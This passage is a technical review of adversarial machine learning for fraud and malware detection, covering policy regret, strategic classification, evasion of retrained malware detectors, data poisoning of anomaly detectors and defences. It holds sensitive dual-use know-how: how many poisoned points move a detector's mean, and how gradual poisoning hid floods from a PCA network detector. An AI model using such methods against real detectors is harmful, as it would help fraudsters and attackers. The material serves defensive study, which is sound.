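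Dal Pozzolo and colleagues rule out having investigators check uncertain cases of card fraud, but they don't test the idea. They argue that investigators have to spend their limited time on the most suspicious payments and would ignore requests to check others. Their results suggest that if 37 of every 100 checked cards are compromised, replacing ten typical checks a day with uncertain cases would miss about four compromised cards a day, minus any found among the replacements. The loss would be smaller if the bank replaced the checks ranked least suspicious. The bank would have to weigh that loss against any additional fraud a better model caught later.

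A model can't learn from requested labels until they arrive, so it may keep requesting labels for similar payments. *Stream-based Active Learning with Verification Latency in Non-stationary Environments* (2022) studies the effect of this delay by giving each requested label a random waiting time. Its test streams include one of 18,159 weather records, with artificial drift added halfway through. This is very different from a stream of millions of payments with very few frauds.

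Active learning also can't replace random audits for measuring performance. It selects payments that the model can't clearly classify, so their fraud rate is a poor guide to fraud among the rest, including any new kind that the model scores as very likely to be genuine.

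## Opponents who respond to the model

Late and missing labels would limit a bank's fraud model even if fraudsters ignored it. When fraudsters respond to the model, each update also changes the fraud that follows. Replaying old payments is then a poor test of a new model, because fraudsters would have responded to that model with different attacks.

### Fixed and reactive opponents

Learning theory distinguishes opponents by whether they can react to the learner. An oblivious opponent, however hostile, fixes the whole sequence of cases in advance. An adaptive opponent chooses each case after seeing what the learner has done so far. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, build this difference into the loss. The loss on case t is f_t(x_t) against an oblivious opponent, which depends only on the current model, while against an adaptive one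 it is f_t(x_1, …, x_t), which depends on every model the learner has used up to then.

Static and dynamic regret compare the learner with other models on the same cases, which can mislead when the learner's decisions affect what cases it sees. Suppose a bank can use rule A or rule B. Under rule A, declined customers get a message naming the check they failed, and thieves use these messages to get all 48 of the next day's frauds past either rule. Under rule B, the bank sends no message and misses 8 frauds a day. If the bank uses rule A for 200 days, it misses about 9,600 frauds. Rule B would have missed the same frauds on the same cases, so the bank's static regret is zero. But if the bank had used rule B from the start, it would have missed only 1,600 frauds.

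Policy regret corrects the comparison by letting the opponent respond to the alternative as well:

policy regret = E[Σ f_t(x_1, …, x_t)] − min over y of Σ f_t(y, …, y)

E averages over any random choices the learner makes. The second sum is the total loss if the learner had used model y, and the opponent had reacted to it, from the start. In the example, policy regret is about 8,000 frauds.

### An early choice that cannot be undone

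Arora and colleagues prove that no learner can keep its policy regret low against every adaptive opponent. Let y be a model that the learner picks for the first case with some probability p above zero. The opponent sets the first loss to 0. Every later loss is 1 if the first model was y and 0 if it was not, whatever the learner does after that. The learner's expected loss over T cases is then p(T − 1). It would have lost nothing if it had used any other model throughout, so its policy regret is at least p(T − 1), which grows in proportion to T.

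The learner chooses between two models and must pick one of them with probability at least one half, so the opponent can cause a policy regret of about 500,000 over a million cases. The ordinary regret is zero because no later choice changes the loss.

Less extreme versions of this opponent are easy to imagine. If a bank's first fraud model ran on customers' phones, thieves could copy it and study it for as long as they liked, and updating the model would not remove their copy. The copy would stay useful as long as later versions resembled the first.

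An opponent can also do lasting damage by imitating the learner. EXP3, a standard algorithm, picks models at random, giving higher probability to those with low past losses. Arora and colleagues describe an opponent that repeats EXP3's calculations and sets each model's loss equal to the probability that EXP3 will pick it. EXP3 ends up choosing almost evenly among the models and keeps losing at a steady rate, while any single model used throughout would have lost very little per case.

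### Opponents with limited memory

A guarantee is possible if the opponent's response depends only on the current model and the m models before it. The learner divides the cases into blocks of length τ, with τ larger than m, and uses one model throughout each block. At the end of a block, it passes the average loss to an ordinary regret-minimizing algorithm, which picks the model for the next block. Only the first m cases in a block can reflect the opponent's response to an earlier model. After that, the opponent behaves as if the current model had always been in place, which is the situation policy regret concerns.

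If the ordinary algorithm has regret of at most R(J) after J rounds, Arora and colleagues show that the policy regret is at most

τ R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ

Longer blocks reduce the second term, because the learner changes models less often, but they increase the first, because the algorithm gets fewer chances to learn. If R(J) is √J, the recommended block length is the cube root of T. For a million cases and m = 10, the blocks have 100 cases each and the bound is about 110,000, or 0.11 per case. For a billion cases, the bound is 0.011 per case.

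This is an argument against updating as often as possible. If a bank changes its model every day and gangs take a week to settle on a response, the bank never learns how any version performs once the gangs have adapted to it. But a bank that leaves its model unchanged for longer is also slower to follow ordinary drift. The guarantee is also limited because it compares the learner only with the best single model. If every fixed model becomes useless once fraudsters have studied it, a bank can match the best one and still lose heavily.

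Low policy regret and low ordinary regret can be incompatible. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a learner that made the same choice in the last two rounds earns ½ for repeating it and 1 for switching. If its choices in those two rounds differed, it earns nothing. Always repeating one choice earns ½ per round, and no other strategy does better in the long run. But switching would have earned 1 in any given round, so ordinary regret grows by ½ each time. The paper also proves that this conflict disappears in a game where both sides pursue their own gain with "stable" low-regret algorithms, whose choices barely change if a few of the other side's recent moves change. Fraudsters pursue their own gain, but it is harder to assume that they learn in such a stable way.

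### People who pay to change their features

Policy regret puts no limit on what an opponent can do or what it costs. Research on strategic classification adds both. According to Podimata (2025), in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, the standard model is a game in which the decision-maker moves first by announcing a rule. Each person then chooses which features to present so as to maximize

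value of the decision − cost of changing the features

Suppose that people with a true credit score of 600 or more repay their loans and others don't. A loan is worth $100 to an applicant, and each extra point on the score costs $5, so an applicant will pay for up to 20 points. If the lender approves everyone who presents a score of at least 600, people with true scores from 580 upwards will get loans. If it raises the threshold to 620, only people with true scores of at least 600 will reach it, and the lender makes no mistakes. However, a reliable applicant with a true score of 600 now has to spend $100 to get a loan worth $100.

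The lender can find this threshold only because it knows what a loan is worth to applicants and what a point costs them. Podimata notes that most of the research assumes such knowledge, and that most of it also treats all applicants as alike. If some applicants can buy points for $2 each, they will buy up to 50, and a threshold of 620 will let through people with true scores as low as 570.

Some changes that people make in response to a model are improvements. In Podimata's examples, a student who studies harder becomes a better candidate, while opening more credit cards raises a person's score without making them more likely to repay. A decision-maker may want to encourage the studying but should discourage the extra cards. In payment fraud there is rarely a change worth encouraging, because a payment with a stolen card is fraud however ordinary it looks.

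### Mistakes with and without manipulation

When people arrive one at a time, theorists count the mistakes a learner makes before it finds a good rule. The simplest case assumes that one of n candidate rules is always right. The halving algorithm predicts by majority vote among the candidates, and after each mistake it discards every rule that voted wrong. Each mistake removes at least half of the remaining candidates, so the algorithm makes at most log₂ n mistakes, or 20 for 2²⁰ (about a million) rules.

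This argument fails under manipulation. Suppose a lender is considering three rules. Rule A approves only applicants with a reference from an employer, rule B only those with one from a landlord, and rule C only those with one from a bank. An applicant who would repay has no reference yet but could get any one of the three. Under any single rule, she would get the required reference and be approved. Under a majority vote, two of the three rules would reject her whichever one she got. She therefore applies without a reference, and the lender wrongly rejects her.

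The lender can't learn from this mistake by halving. If it discards every rule that rejects an application without references, it discards all three, including the right one. If it considers how she would have responded to each rule, it finds that all three would have approved her, so it discards none and repeats the mistake with every such applicant after her.

Better algorithms can limit their mistakes, but the limit is higher than it would be without manipulation. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) describes the possible changes as a network that links each set of features to the sets a person could present instead. Let k_out be the largest number of feature sets that one person can present, and k_in the largest number of original feature sets that can lead to the same presented set. The Littlestone dimension, L, is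 the number of mistakes that an opponent can force on the best deterministic algorithm when nobody manipulates their features. L is at most log₂ n. The last column of the table leaves out constants and logarithms, and uses L = 20 and k_out = k_in = 10.

| What people do | Worst-case mistakes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Present their true features | L | 20 |
| Respond to the published rule, and stay put if nothing would help | k_out L | 200 |
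| Respond to the published rule, but may also move when nothing would help | k_in k_out L | 2,000 |
| Respond to a weighted average of past rules | up to k_in k_out L / (1 − g) | up to 20,000 |

All four rows rest on the assumption that some rule would classify everyone correctly even after people had responded to it. Such a rule may not exist for fraud, so a bank should use the table to compare situations, not as a forecast.

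### Hiding the model or choosing it at random

The last row of the table describes a decision-maker who keeps the current rule secret. Shao and colleagues assume that people know the earlier rules, as applicants to a university may know past cutoff scores, and guess the current one from a weighted average in which each rule counts g times as much as the one after it (g = 0.9 in the example). The paper finds that secrecy can multiply the number of mistakes. It also proves that k_in and 1/(1 − g) are each unavoidable for deterministic algorithms in some circumstances, but not that a learner must always incur both at once.

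Much of the damage comes from applicants who change their features when doing so can't help them. If the lender publishes its rule, an applicant it would reject whatever she did has no reason to change her features, so after a wrong rejection the lender sees her true ones. An applicant who is guessing from old rules may change her features for nothing, and the lender then can't tell which of up to k_in starting points she came from. Her guesses also take time to catch up with a new rule.

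This result applies to people who know every past rule exactly, whereas a thief has to infer a bank's fraud rules from which payments go through. It therefore doesn't show that banks, which usually keep these rules secret, should stop doing so. Podimata notes that researchers have proposed several models of people with partial information but have not settled on a standard one. The result does show that secrecy isn't automatically safe, especially where honest customers also adjust their behaviour to what they think the bank wants.

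Choosing the rule at random is of limited help. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) studies a lender that draws a rule at random for each applicant and reveals it before she responds. If a perfect rule exists, randomizing can reduce mistakes over short periods. One of the paper's algorithms usually draws from the rules that are still possible, but occasionally approves everyone. Applicants then have no need to manipulate their features, so the lender sees the true ones and can discard the rules that fail on them. This resembles a bank's random audit of payments it would normally decline, and is similarly expensive.

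With a million rules, this algorithm makes on the order of 83 mistakes in 500 cases, compared with 200 in the table. The advantage disappears after about 2,900 cases, which a bank with 10,000 payments a day would reach in seven hours. Hutton and colleagues prove that over long periods no randomized method can make fewer mistakes than the order of k_out L, so the lower bound for deterministic methods applies to every method.

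If no rule is perfect, randomizing helps more. The paper lowers the upper bound on regret from about T^(3/4) to √(T log n), the same order as without manipulation. For a million cases and a million rules, constants aside, the bound on average regret falls from about 0.07 to 0.004 per case. To achieve this, the learner must sometimes use rules from outside the original list and must reveal each rule it draws. Hutton and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Ahmadi and others that if the learner announces only the probabilities and hides the draw, its regret can grow in proportion to T.

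### Retraining and robustness in malware detectors

Theory gives worst cases, while the best measurements of an active opponent come from malware detection, where researchers can date each sample and run automated attackers against real detectors. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) used 224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024, about 10% of them malware. They trained seven kinds of detector on apps from 2021 or 2022 and tested them on later ones. Their attacker takes malware the detectors catch, alters it without changing what it does, and submits it again. The attack success rate is the share of these initially caught samples that get through within twenty submissions, so it excludes malware the detectors would have missed anyway.

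Detectors became easier to evade as they aged. An attacker who saw only a detector's verdicts evaded detection with 70% of malware from the detector's training year and 79% from the year after. The rate rose to 89% after two years and 95% after three. Drift therefore makes a detector miss more malware, whether or not an attacker has altered it.

The study then compared five ways of maintaining a detector. The accuracy score in the table is F1 on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged over a three-year test. The other columns give success rates for an attacker with full access to the detector and for one that saw only its verdicts.

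| Maintenance | Accuracy score | Attacker with full access | Attacker who sees verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Monthly retraining on new labels | 49.8 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Adversarial training at the start | 29.5 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Adversarial training, then monthly retraining | 47.9 | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Both every month | 49.0 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Monthly retraining, with 400 new labels selected through active learning, nearly doubled the accuracy score but hardly hindered the attacker. Adversarial training adds altered malware to the training data so that the detector learns to recognise it. When McFadden and colleagues did this only at the start, it stopped almost every attack but barely improved accuracy, and later retraining on ordinary samples removed some of the protection. Finally, they ran a simulated attacker on each month's new malware and added the altered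 samples to that month's update, which kept nearly all of the accuracy and the protection.

The attackers in this comparison had learned to evade detectors from the original training period and did not learn again after each update, so the 0.6% figure is less reassuring than it looks. In theoretical terms, they were much closer to oblivious opponents than to adaptive ones. In a separate test of adversarially trained detectors, an attacker with full access succeeded with 9.9% of samples.

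New methods of attack did far more damage. McFadden and colleagues trained the detectors against half of the known ways to alter an app. An attacker limited to the same half succeeded with 8.7% of samples, while the same type of attacker with the full set succeeded with 91.3%. Adversarial training thus protects against alterations the defender has anticipated, but real opponents keep looking for others.

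Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, reached a similar conclusion with a detector designed to follow drift. In each of five monthly periods in 2024, they updated the detector with 500 labelled files and tested it on Windows malware from the following month. One attack used full access to the detector and changed its numerical inputs. The other used only the detector's score and changed the malware file itself. Without a defence, the first attack succeeded every time and the second 13% of the time. Adversarial training cut these rates to as little as 3.2% and about 5%, respectively.

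However, each defence worked only against the attack it was built for. Detectors trained against altered files failed every time when the attacker changed the input numbers, and training against changed inputs gave no consistent protection against altered files. Some defences also failed against a stronger version of the attack they were built for. One, which allowed for small changes to the input, failed every time when the changes were four times as large.

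The 13% is probably the better guide to real attacks on this detector, because an attacker who changes the input numbers directly may end up with values that no working program could produce, as McFadden and colleagues also point out. But each test used only 54 to 541 files, because Li and colleagues attacked only malware that every detector had caught, to compare them fairly. The most thorough defence against altered files added little protection, lowered the detection rate for ordinary malware by 32 to 44 percentage points, and took 77 times as long to train.

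The two studies differ on whether protection against one attacker extends to another. In the REPLICANT tests, detectors trained against one attacker also resisted a second, which succeeded with 16.3% of samples. But both attackers chose from the same list of alterations and differed only in how they chose, whereas the attacks that Li and colleagues compared made entirely different kinds of change.

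All of this depends on fresh labels. In *SEED*, Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues (2026) estimate that a typical analyst can label about 80 samples a day, so 400 labels take one analyst a working week. They also found that a leading method for following drift did much worse when its training data was only partly labelled. On one set of Windows malware, its score, measured over time, fell from 0.795 to 0.613. Their own method reached 0.810 with a fifth of the labels in its initial training data.

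### Do language-model detectors age more slowly?

Some researchers hope to avoid constant relabelling by using large language models. Malware authors can easily change how a program is written, but it is harder to change what it has to do, such as hiding files or restarting after a reboot. A language model that recognises harmful behaviour might therefore stay accurate longer than a detector that relies on file sizes and byte counts.

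*Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The model wrote 13,998 detection rules from reports of what 4,307 malware samples did in an isolated test environment. The researchers kept the 8,648 rules that worked and raised no false alarms on 7,006 harmless files. Trident combines these rules with the language model's own verdict and a conventional decision-tree model that examines each file without running it. All the training samples date from September 2019 or earlier, and the tests cover the following twelve months.

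The decision-tree model's F1 score fell from 0.975 to 0.91 over the year, while Trident's began and ended at 0.975. Without any new labels, Trident caught 96.4% of malware, compared with 95.8% for a decision-tree model retrained every month on 1% of the previous month's files. Trident also raised fewer false alarms. The behavioural rules mostly missed samples whose reports contained little information, either because the program had crashed or had detected the test environment and done nothing harmful. An opponent who knew that a detector relied on these reports would have a reason to produce more such samples.

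The comparison has a serious weakness, which Saul and colleagues acknowledge. Gemini's training data runs to January 2025, more than four years after the test period, so it may include information about this malware, and the model may even have memorized it. The decision-tree model didn't have this advantage. Such exposure would make Gemini's performance appear to decline more slowly over time.

To check for this, the researchers collected malware first seen in 2026. A newer version of Gemini with the same training cutoff wrote rules from 4,307 of these samples, and the rules caught 93.9% of another 589. The rules for the older data had caught 94.2%. This is good evidence that the model can write useful rules for malware it has never seen. The test provides little evidence about how well the rules work as malware changes, because the paper doesn't describe any time gap between the samples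 used to write the rules and those used to test them. The researchers also had no new harmless files, so they could not measure false alarms on current software.

Zeng, Xian and colleagues (2026) make a similar claim for Android in *Moirae*. In their system, several language-model agents examine an app's screens, its responses to the user and its system calls, and another agent classifies the app. They compared it with conventional detectors trained on apps from 2011 to 2016. On a set of apps published in 2020, Moirae's F1 score was 92.2 and the best rival's was 89.0. On a 2017 set, the scores were 84.7 and 69.8.

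These apps were new to the conventional detectors but not necessarily to the language models, which came out years after the datasets. On apps from 2017 to 2021, Moirae had the highest accuracy, 89.2%, but its F1 score of 79.6 was lower than those of two rivals. Neither measure allows a fair comparison, because both depend on the share of malware among the test apps. The published figures imply that this share was about a quarter for Moirae and about half for the rivals.

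A convincing test would freeze the language model and its rules, wait a year, and then measure detection and false alarms on files created after the model was trained. It would also need opponents who knew what the detector checks for. Until someone runs such a test, slower ageing is a plausible hypothesis with encouraging but weak support.

### What limits fraudsters, and how fast they adapt

Malware authors can easily test their work. Saul and colleagues cite research showing that developers often submit early versions to public scanning services and revise them until no scanner flags them. A card thief can't test as easily, because each attempt exposes a stolen card, which the bank may then block. The thief usually learns only whether the payment went through. He can imitate a cardholder's habits if he knows them, but then he can buy only what the cardholder would plausibly buy, which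 may be worth little to him. The REPLICANT tests allowed twenty attempts per sample, which would be a generous assumption for payment fraud.

In 2022, Amazon researchers described FraudFox, a system for adapting to such opponents. It combines risk scores from several fraud checks and continually adjusts the weight of each, using an extended Kalman filter (a method for tracking a changing quantity through noisy measurements). It then decides which orders to pass and which to send to investigators, within limits on the number of investigations or the losses from fraud. The researchers report that Amazon uses the system and that it improved results, but this is the company's own account. Changing the weights is quicker than building a new model, and it helps if thieves have learned to pass one check but not the others. It can't help against fraud that passes every check, and it still depends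 on labels that arrive late.

There is little direct evidence that AI tools help opponents adapt faster, though many people expect them to. Saul and colleagues' statement that attacks should grow in scale and sophistication as criminals gain access to such tools is a projection. They also cite Microsoft's claim that it blocked 4.5 million new malware files a day in 2025, but Microsoft sells security products, and the count doesn't show how many files were trivial variants or how quickly attackers responded to detectors. The paper also includes the FBI's estimate of over $50 million in losses to malware and ransomware, which measures harm rather than how quickly attackers adapt.

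The REPLICANT tests compared an attacker that had learned from experience with one that chose its alterations at random. Across all tested combinations of detectors, the learning attacker succeeded with 78.8% of samples and needed 7.4 submissions on average, compared with 59.4% and 10.4 for the random one. When the learning attacker had practised on a detector of the same type as its target, it needed 3.6 submissions, compared with 10.0 for the random one. In the laboratory, learning can therefore save an attacker about 30% to 60% of its attempts. The time this would save a fraud gang depends on how quickly it can get and try new cards. A bank could measure how quickly the gang adapts more directly by recording how long fraud losses take to return to their earlier level after each model update.

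## Opponents who corrupt the training data

Poisoning differs from evasion because the opponent changes the model instead of his own behaviour. Every channel that keeps a model current gives him a way to do this. A bank's fraud model learns from payments, disputes and investigators' phone calls, and a thief can take part in all three. A pump monitor learns from sensors, which someone can replace or reprogram. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) describes an opponent who can add data but can't edit existing data. If the operator retrains the model after drift alarms, an opponent who can set off an alarm can also partly control when the model learns.

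*Online AutoML* (2026) tests poisoning on a continuously updated model for network traffic and distinguishes two kinds of attack. An availability attack lowers the model's overall accuracy. An integrity attack causes errors only on the cases the opponent cares about, so the operator may not notice it.

### Moving a running mean

Kloft and Laskov study a detector that is simple enough to analyse exactly. It keeps the mean of past data points, flags any new point farther than R from that mean, and updates the mean with the points it doesn't flag. The opponent wants the detector to accept a point that it now flags, so he has to move the mean some distance D towards that point. He knows the detector's current state, and in the simplest case he supplies every new point.

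Each of his points must lie within R of the mean, because otherwise the detector rejects it. One point can therefore move the mean by at most R divided by the number of points in the mean. If the detector starts with n points and keeps everything, the largest possible moves are R/(n+1), R/(n+2) and so on. After i points they add up to at most R × ln(1 + i/n). Setting this equal to D gives the number of points the opponent needs:

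i = n(e^(D/R) − 1)

If the detector instead uses a moving average in which every new point has weight 1/n, the moves don't shrink. They add up to iR/n, so the opponent needs only

i = nD/R

The table shows both results for n = 1,000, with a third column for a strict sliding window that drops its oldest point each time.

| Distance to move the mean | All data kept | Moving average | Sliding window |
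|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 R | 197 points | 180 points | about 170 points |
| R | 1,718 points | 1,000 points | about 690 points |
| 5 R | about 147,000 points | 5,000 points | about 2,700 points |

The sliding window can move up to about twice as fast as the moving average, because the point it drops lies behind the current mean. Kloft and Laskov treat the two as essentially equivalent. They also simulated dropping the stored point nearest to the new one, which keeps the data varied, but the opponent still needed only a linear number of points.

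A short window lets a model follow drift, but it also lets an opponent move the mean a long way with few poisoned points. Keeping all the data hardly helps when the opponent needs to move the mean only a short way. When Kloft and Laskov tested the detector on real requests to a web server, hiding an attack required moving the mean by only 0.06 to 0.18 R. At 0.18 R, an opponent needs just 9% more points against a detector that keeps all its data than against one with a short window. In a test with 250 training points, an opponent who fully controlled the new data had to replace at most 35% of the training points to hide any of 20 kinds of attack.

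### Opponents who supply part of the data

Most opponents have to share the stream with genuine users, whose data pull the mean back. Let ν be the opponent's share of new points, and suppose that he has already moved the mean a distance D from the genuine centre. Each of his points moves it forward by at most R/n, and each genuine point moves it back by D/n on average. The mean stops advancing when these balance, at

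D = R × ν/(1 − ν)

On average, an opponent with 5% of the data can move the mean by 0.053 R, one with half the data can move it by R, and one with 83% can move it by 5 R. Continuing the attack for longer doesn't make up for a smaller share. Kloft and Laskov regard this limit as a much stronger guarantee than the exponential number of points needed to poison a detector that keeps all its data.

For the web traffic, by the formula, an opponent needed to control between 5.5% and 15% of all requests, depending on the attack he wanted to hide. In a simulation of one attack, he succeeded with a 16% share and failed with 14%, close to the formula's threshold of 15.2%. On a busy website, even 5% of requests would be hard to supply.

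The formula assumes that the detector learns from all genuine points, including those it would flag after the mean has moved. Kloft and Laskov call this assumption artificial and replace it with a limit on false alarms. If the detector flags more than a share α of genuine points, the operator restores a safe version and stops updating. For ν = 5% and α = 0.5%, the ceiling rises only from 0.053 R to 0.058 R. Both results also assume that the distribution of genuine data never changes, and neither shows how much an opponent gains when real drift also moves the centre.

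The opponent's share also depends on how the operator divides the data. Suppose thieves make 50 of a bank's 10,000 daily payments. They supply 0.5% of the whole stream and can barely move its average. But if the bank keeps a separate average for each shop, and the thieves make all 50 payments at one shop that gets 100 other payments a day, they supply a third of that shop's data and can move its average by half of R.

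Frequent updates can concentrate poisoned data. A thousand poisoned payments make up 0.1% of a history of a million payments, but 10% of a nightly batch of 10,000. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) notes that most standard defences, such as removing outliers, rely on the poisoned fraction being small, and concludes that they are poorly suited to models that learn from a sequence of tasks.

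### Gradual poisoning of a traffic detector

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, measured the effect on a more realistic detector. It monitored the backbone of Abilene, an American research network, using five-minute averages of traffic on 54 links. The detector applied principal component analysis (PCA) to a week of data to learn the four main patterns in which traffic on the links rose and fell together. It then flagged traffic that fitted these patterns badly, such as the flood of a denial-of-service attack. The opponent controlled one site and added junk traffic during the training week, so that the detector would learn to treat variation along the later flood's route as normal.

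*Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* reports that a detector trained on clean data missed 4% of floods. Adding an average of 4% to the traffic on the affected links during training doubled that rate, and adding 10% raised it to 24%. When the opponent instead increased traffic by 5% a week for three weeks, the flood had a 50% chance of going undetected. Those increases compound to about 16%, and a growing network could produce similar figures without any opponent. According to the paper, the gradual attack takes moderately longer but needs far less junk traffic.

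Letting the detector learn more than four patterns, the obvious fix, did not help. Rubinstein and colleagues tested one network and one kind of detector, and their opponent needed control of a site on the backbone, so the percentages don't transfer to other systems. But weekly retraining clearly helped the opponent, because each new model treated the previous week's poisoned traffic as normal.

### Poisoning an industrial detector

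Industrial detectors at first looked much harder to poison. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) used recordings from SWaT, a scaled-down water treatment plant in Singapore. The detector was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses and then reconstructs sensor readings. It raised an alert if the reconstruction was too far from the original, and it retrained on recent readings that had raised no alert. The opponent wanted to send a false reading later without raising an alert, such as a low water level that would make the plant overfill a tank.

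The researchers could not hide any of the ten recorded attacks at full size. When they shrank the false readings, four attacks succeeded, although one of these was so small that it would have raised no alert even without poisoning. Lowering the alert threshold stopped that one, and giving the detector two more related signals stopped the other three.

Kravchik and Shabtai attribute the model's resistance to poisoning partly to physics. Water level, inflow and the state of the pumps depend on one another, so a false level reading contradicts the other readings. An opponent who controls one sensor has to teach the model a false relation while keeping its predictions for normal operation accurate, because inaccurate predictions would cause alerts.

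A year later, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, poisoned a similar detector for the same plant. All seven attacks they tried succeeded when the detector examined readings in sequences of two, and most needed only one to three poisoned training samples. With sequences of ten or more readings, one attack failed with both methods they tried, and the others usually needed more poisoned data.

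The extra signals can't explain why the results differ, because for two of the attacks both studies used the same four signals, sequence length and alert threshold for the detector. Poisoning failed in the 2020 study, even for greatly reduced attacks, but succeeded in the 2021 study.

The attacks are a more likely explanation. Most of the recorded attacks used false readings far outside the normal range, and one reached 1.8 on a scale where normal readings ran from 0 to 1. The recordings didn't include the true readings during an attack, so for the 2021 study the researchers recreated the attacks by altering normal data. None of the recreated attacks moved a reading by more than the width of its normal range. The researchers also changed how they trained the detector, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. Still, both studies suggest that poisoning works best when the later attack resembles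 something the plant might do.

The opponent in both studies had the advantage of knowing everything about the detector. Using recorded data also helped him, because the plant couldn't react to false readings. Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, therefore added a simulated chemical plant whose controllers respond to the poisoned readings. They point out that such responses can make the poisoning easier to detect and the final attack less effective.

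### False labels in payment fraud

In payment fraud, the opponent can influence labels as well as inputs. Because banks label undisputed payments as genuine by default, a gang can make a payment pattern look normal by repeating it from accounts it controls. But the gang has to fund these payments and make enough of them to matter among the genuine payments of the same kind.

False disputes have the opposite effect. A customer who disputes a purchase she made herself adds a fraud label to ordinary behaviour, and enough such labels would teach the model to decline honest customers. Some customers do this to get their money back, so a bank can have poisoned labels without an organised opponent.

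A false label does more harm when the bank gives it more weight. When Dal Pozzolo and colleagues gave investigators' feedback the same total weight as late labels, one checked card counted roughly as much as 1,000 ordinary payments. To exploit this, an opponent needs an investigator to choose his card and then believe what he says on the phone.

Labels from random audits are harder to corrupt, because the opponent can't choose which payments the bank will check. Active learning offers less protection, because an opponent who knows the model can submit payments it will score as uncertain, and those are the ones selected for labeling. These conclusions follow from how banks collect labels. The measurements of poisoning come from network traffic and industrial sensors, so a bank can't use them to estimate its own risk.

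### Poisoning that looks like genuine change

Suppose night-time gift card purchases grow from 1% to 5% of a bank's payments over a month, and nobody disputes them. Customers may have taken up a new habit, or a gang may be training the bank's fraud model to accept such purchases before a large theft. If the gang's purchases exactly match those customers would make, the bank's records have the same distribution in both cases. A filter that rejects the gang's payments 90% of the time then also rejects the genuine ones 90% of the time. Labels don't help, because both sets of payments are labeled "genuine". The bank needs other evidence, such as who opened the accounts and when.

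Real opponents rarely copy genuine behaviour so well, and a filter can use whatever differences remain. But a limit on how fast a model may change applies to honest data too. In the detector with a moving average, no accepted point can move the mean by more than R/n. With a window of 1,000, moving the mean by 5R takes at least 5,000 points. If the bank with 10,000 payments a day lengthened the window to 100,000, an opponent who supplied every payment would need at least 50 days to move the mean that far, and the detector would take at least as long to follow an equally large genuine change.

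A sudden genuine change can be worse. If all honest data jump to a point 3 R from the old mean, with little spread around it, the detector flags every new point, learns from none of them, and never adapts unless a person intervenes. Kravchik and Shabtai train only on readings that raise no alert, which they justify by assuming that concept drift is gradual. That assumption fails when an operator installs a new pump, and the training rule doesn't keep out a patient opponent, whose changes are also gradual.

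An opponent can also benefit from the filter itself. Kloft and Laskov propose a false-alarm limit, under which the operator stops updating the model when the detector flags too many genuine points. An opponent who can push the false-alarm rate over that limit can stop the model from learning. In tests by McFadden and colleagues, malware detectors became easier to evade as they aged.

### Defences

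Robust estimates, such as the median, limit the influence of extreme data. Suppose that genuine payment amounts at a shop follow a bell curve and an opponent supplies 10% of all payments, each of them huge. He can move the mean as far as he likes by making his payments larger, but the median moves by only 0.14 standard deviations, however large they are. With a 40% share he can move the median by almost one standard deviation, and with more than half he can move it as far as he likes.

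*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) presents a defence against poisoning for the network detector. *Integrity Attack Case Study* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) describes replacing PCA with a more robust way of finding the main traffic patterns. Such methods suit poisoning that relies on a few extreme measurements. They are less useful when every poisoned point looks ordinary, and they also give less weight to legitimate new behaviour. If a new kind of genuine customer makes 10% of payments, those payments move the median as little as the opponent's do.

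One defense is to limit the share of the training data that any source can supply. With a limit of 5%, the formula for partial control gives a bound of about 0.053 R on how far an opponent who controls one source can move the mean. The limit has to apply to each estimate separately, or the thieves at the small shop will still supply a third of its data. The operator also has to know which data come from the same source. A plant can count its sensors, but as Kravchik and colleagues point out, related sensors often have the same location and supplier, so one intruder may control several. A gang with 20 accounts will look like 20 customers unless the bank can link the accounts. The limit also makes the model learn less from a large honest source.

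The operator can keep a reference set of verified cases that the opponent can't alter, and test each new version of the model on it before release. The set needs examples of the attacks that the operator fears as well as normal cases. In both industrial studies, poisoning counted as a success only if the detector still raised no false alarms on clean data, so a successful integrity attack would by definition pass a test on normal cases alone. Even with attack examples, the test provides little evidence about attacks that nobody thought to include. The set also becomes outdated after real drift. A model that has adapted correctly will then do worse on the old cases, and the operator may mistake this for poisoning.

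The held-out set must also be large enough to estimate the false-alarm rate reliably. Kloft and Laskov found 0.5% a reasonable limit for this rate in their web traffic, and they estimated the rate on 500 held-out requests. At 0.5%, only two or three of those requests would be false alarms, so one more or fewer would change the estimate substantially.

Partly for this reason, they suggest delayed acceptance, in which the operator holds new data back, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the false-alarm rate with confidence. In payment fraud, a longer delay would also give customers time to dispute fraudulent payments before the model learned to treat them as genuine. However, delay makes the training data older, and a one-day delay would not have exposed the three-week campaign against the network detector. To catch gradual poisoning, the operator has to compare new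 data with data from before the poisoning began, as well as with last week's.

Kravchik and colleagues tested three changes to the detector itself:

- In the water plant data, the alert threshold could fall from 0.2 to 0.05 without false alarms, and lower thresholds forced the opponent to add more poisoned data or made the attack fail.
- Longer sequences had a similar effect and reduced the detector's average F1 score only slightly, from 0.846 to between 0.824 and 0.831.
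- Two detectors with different sequence lengths, either of which could raise an alert, were harder to poison than one. On artificial signals, the largest attack tested took 8 poisoned samples against the short-sequence detector alone, 5 against the other and 62 against both together.

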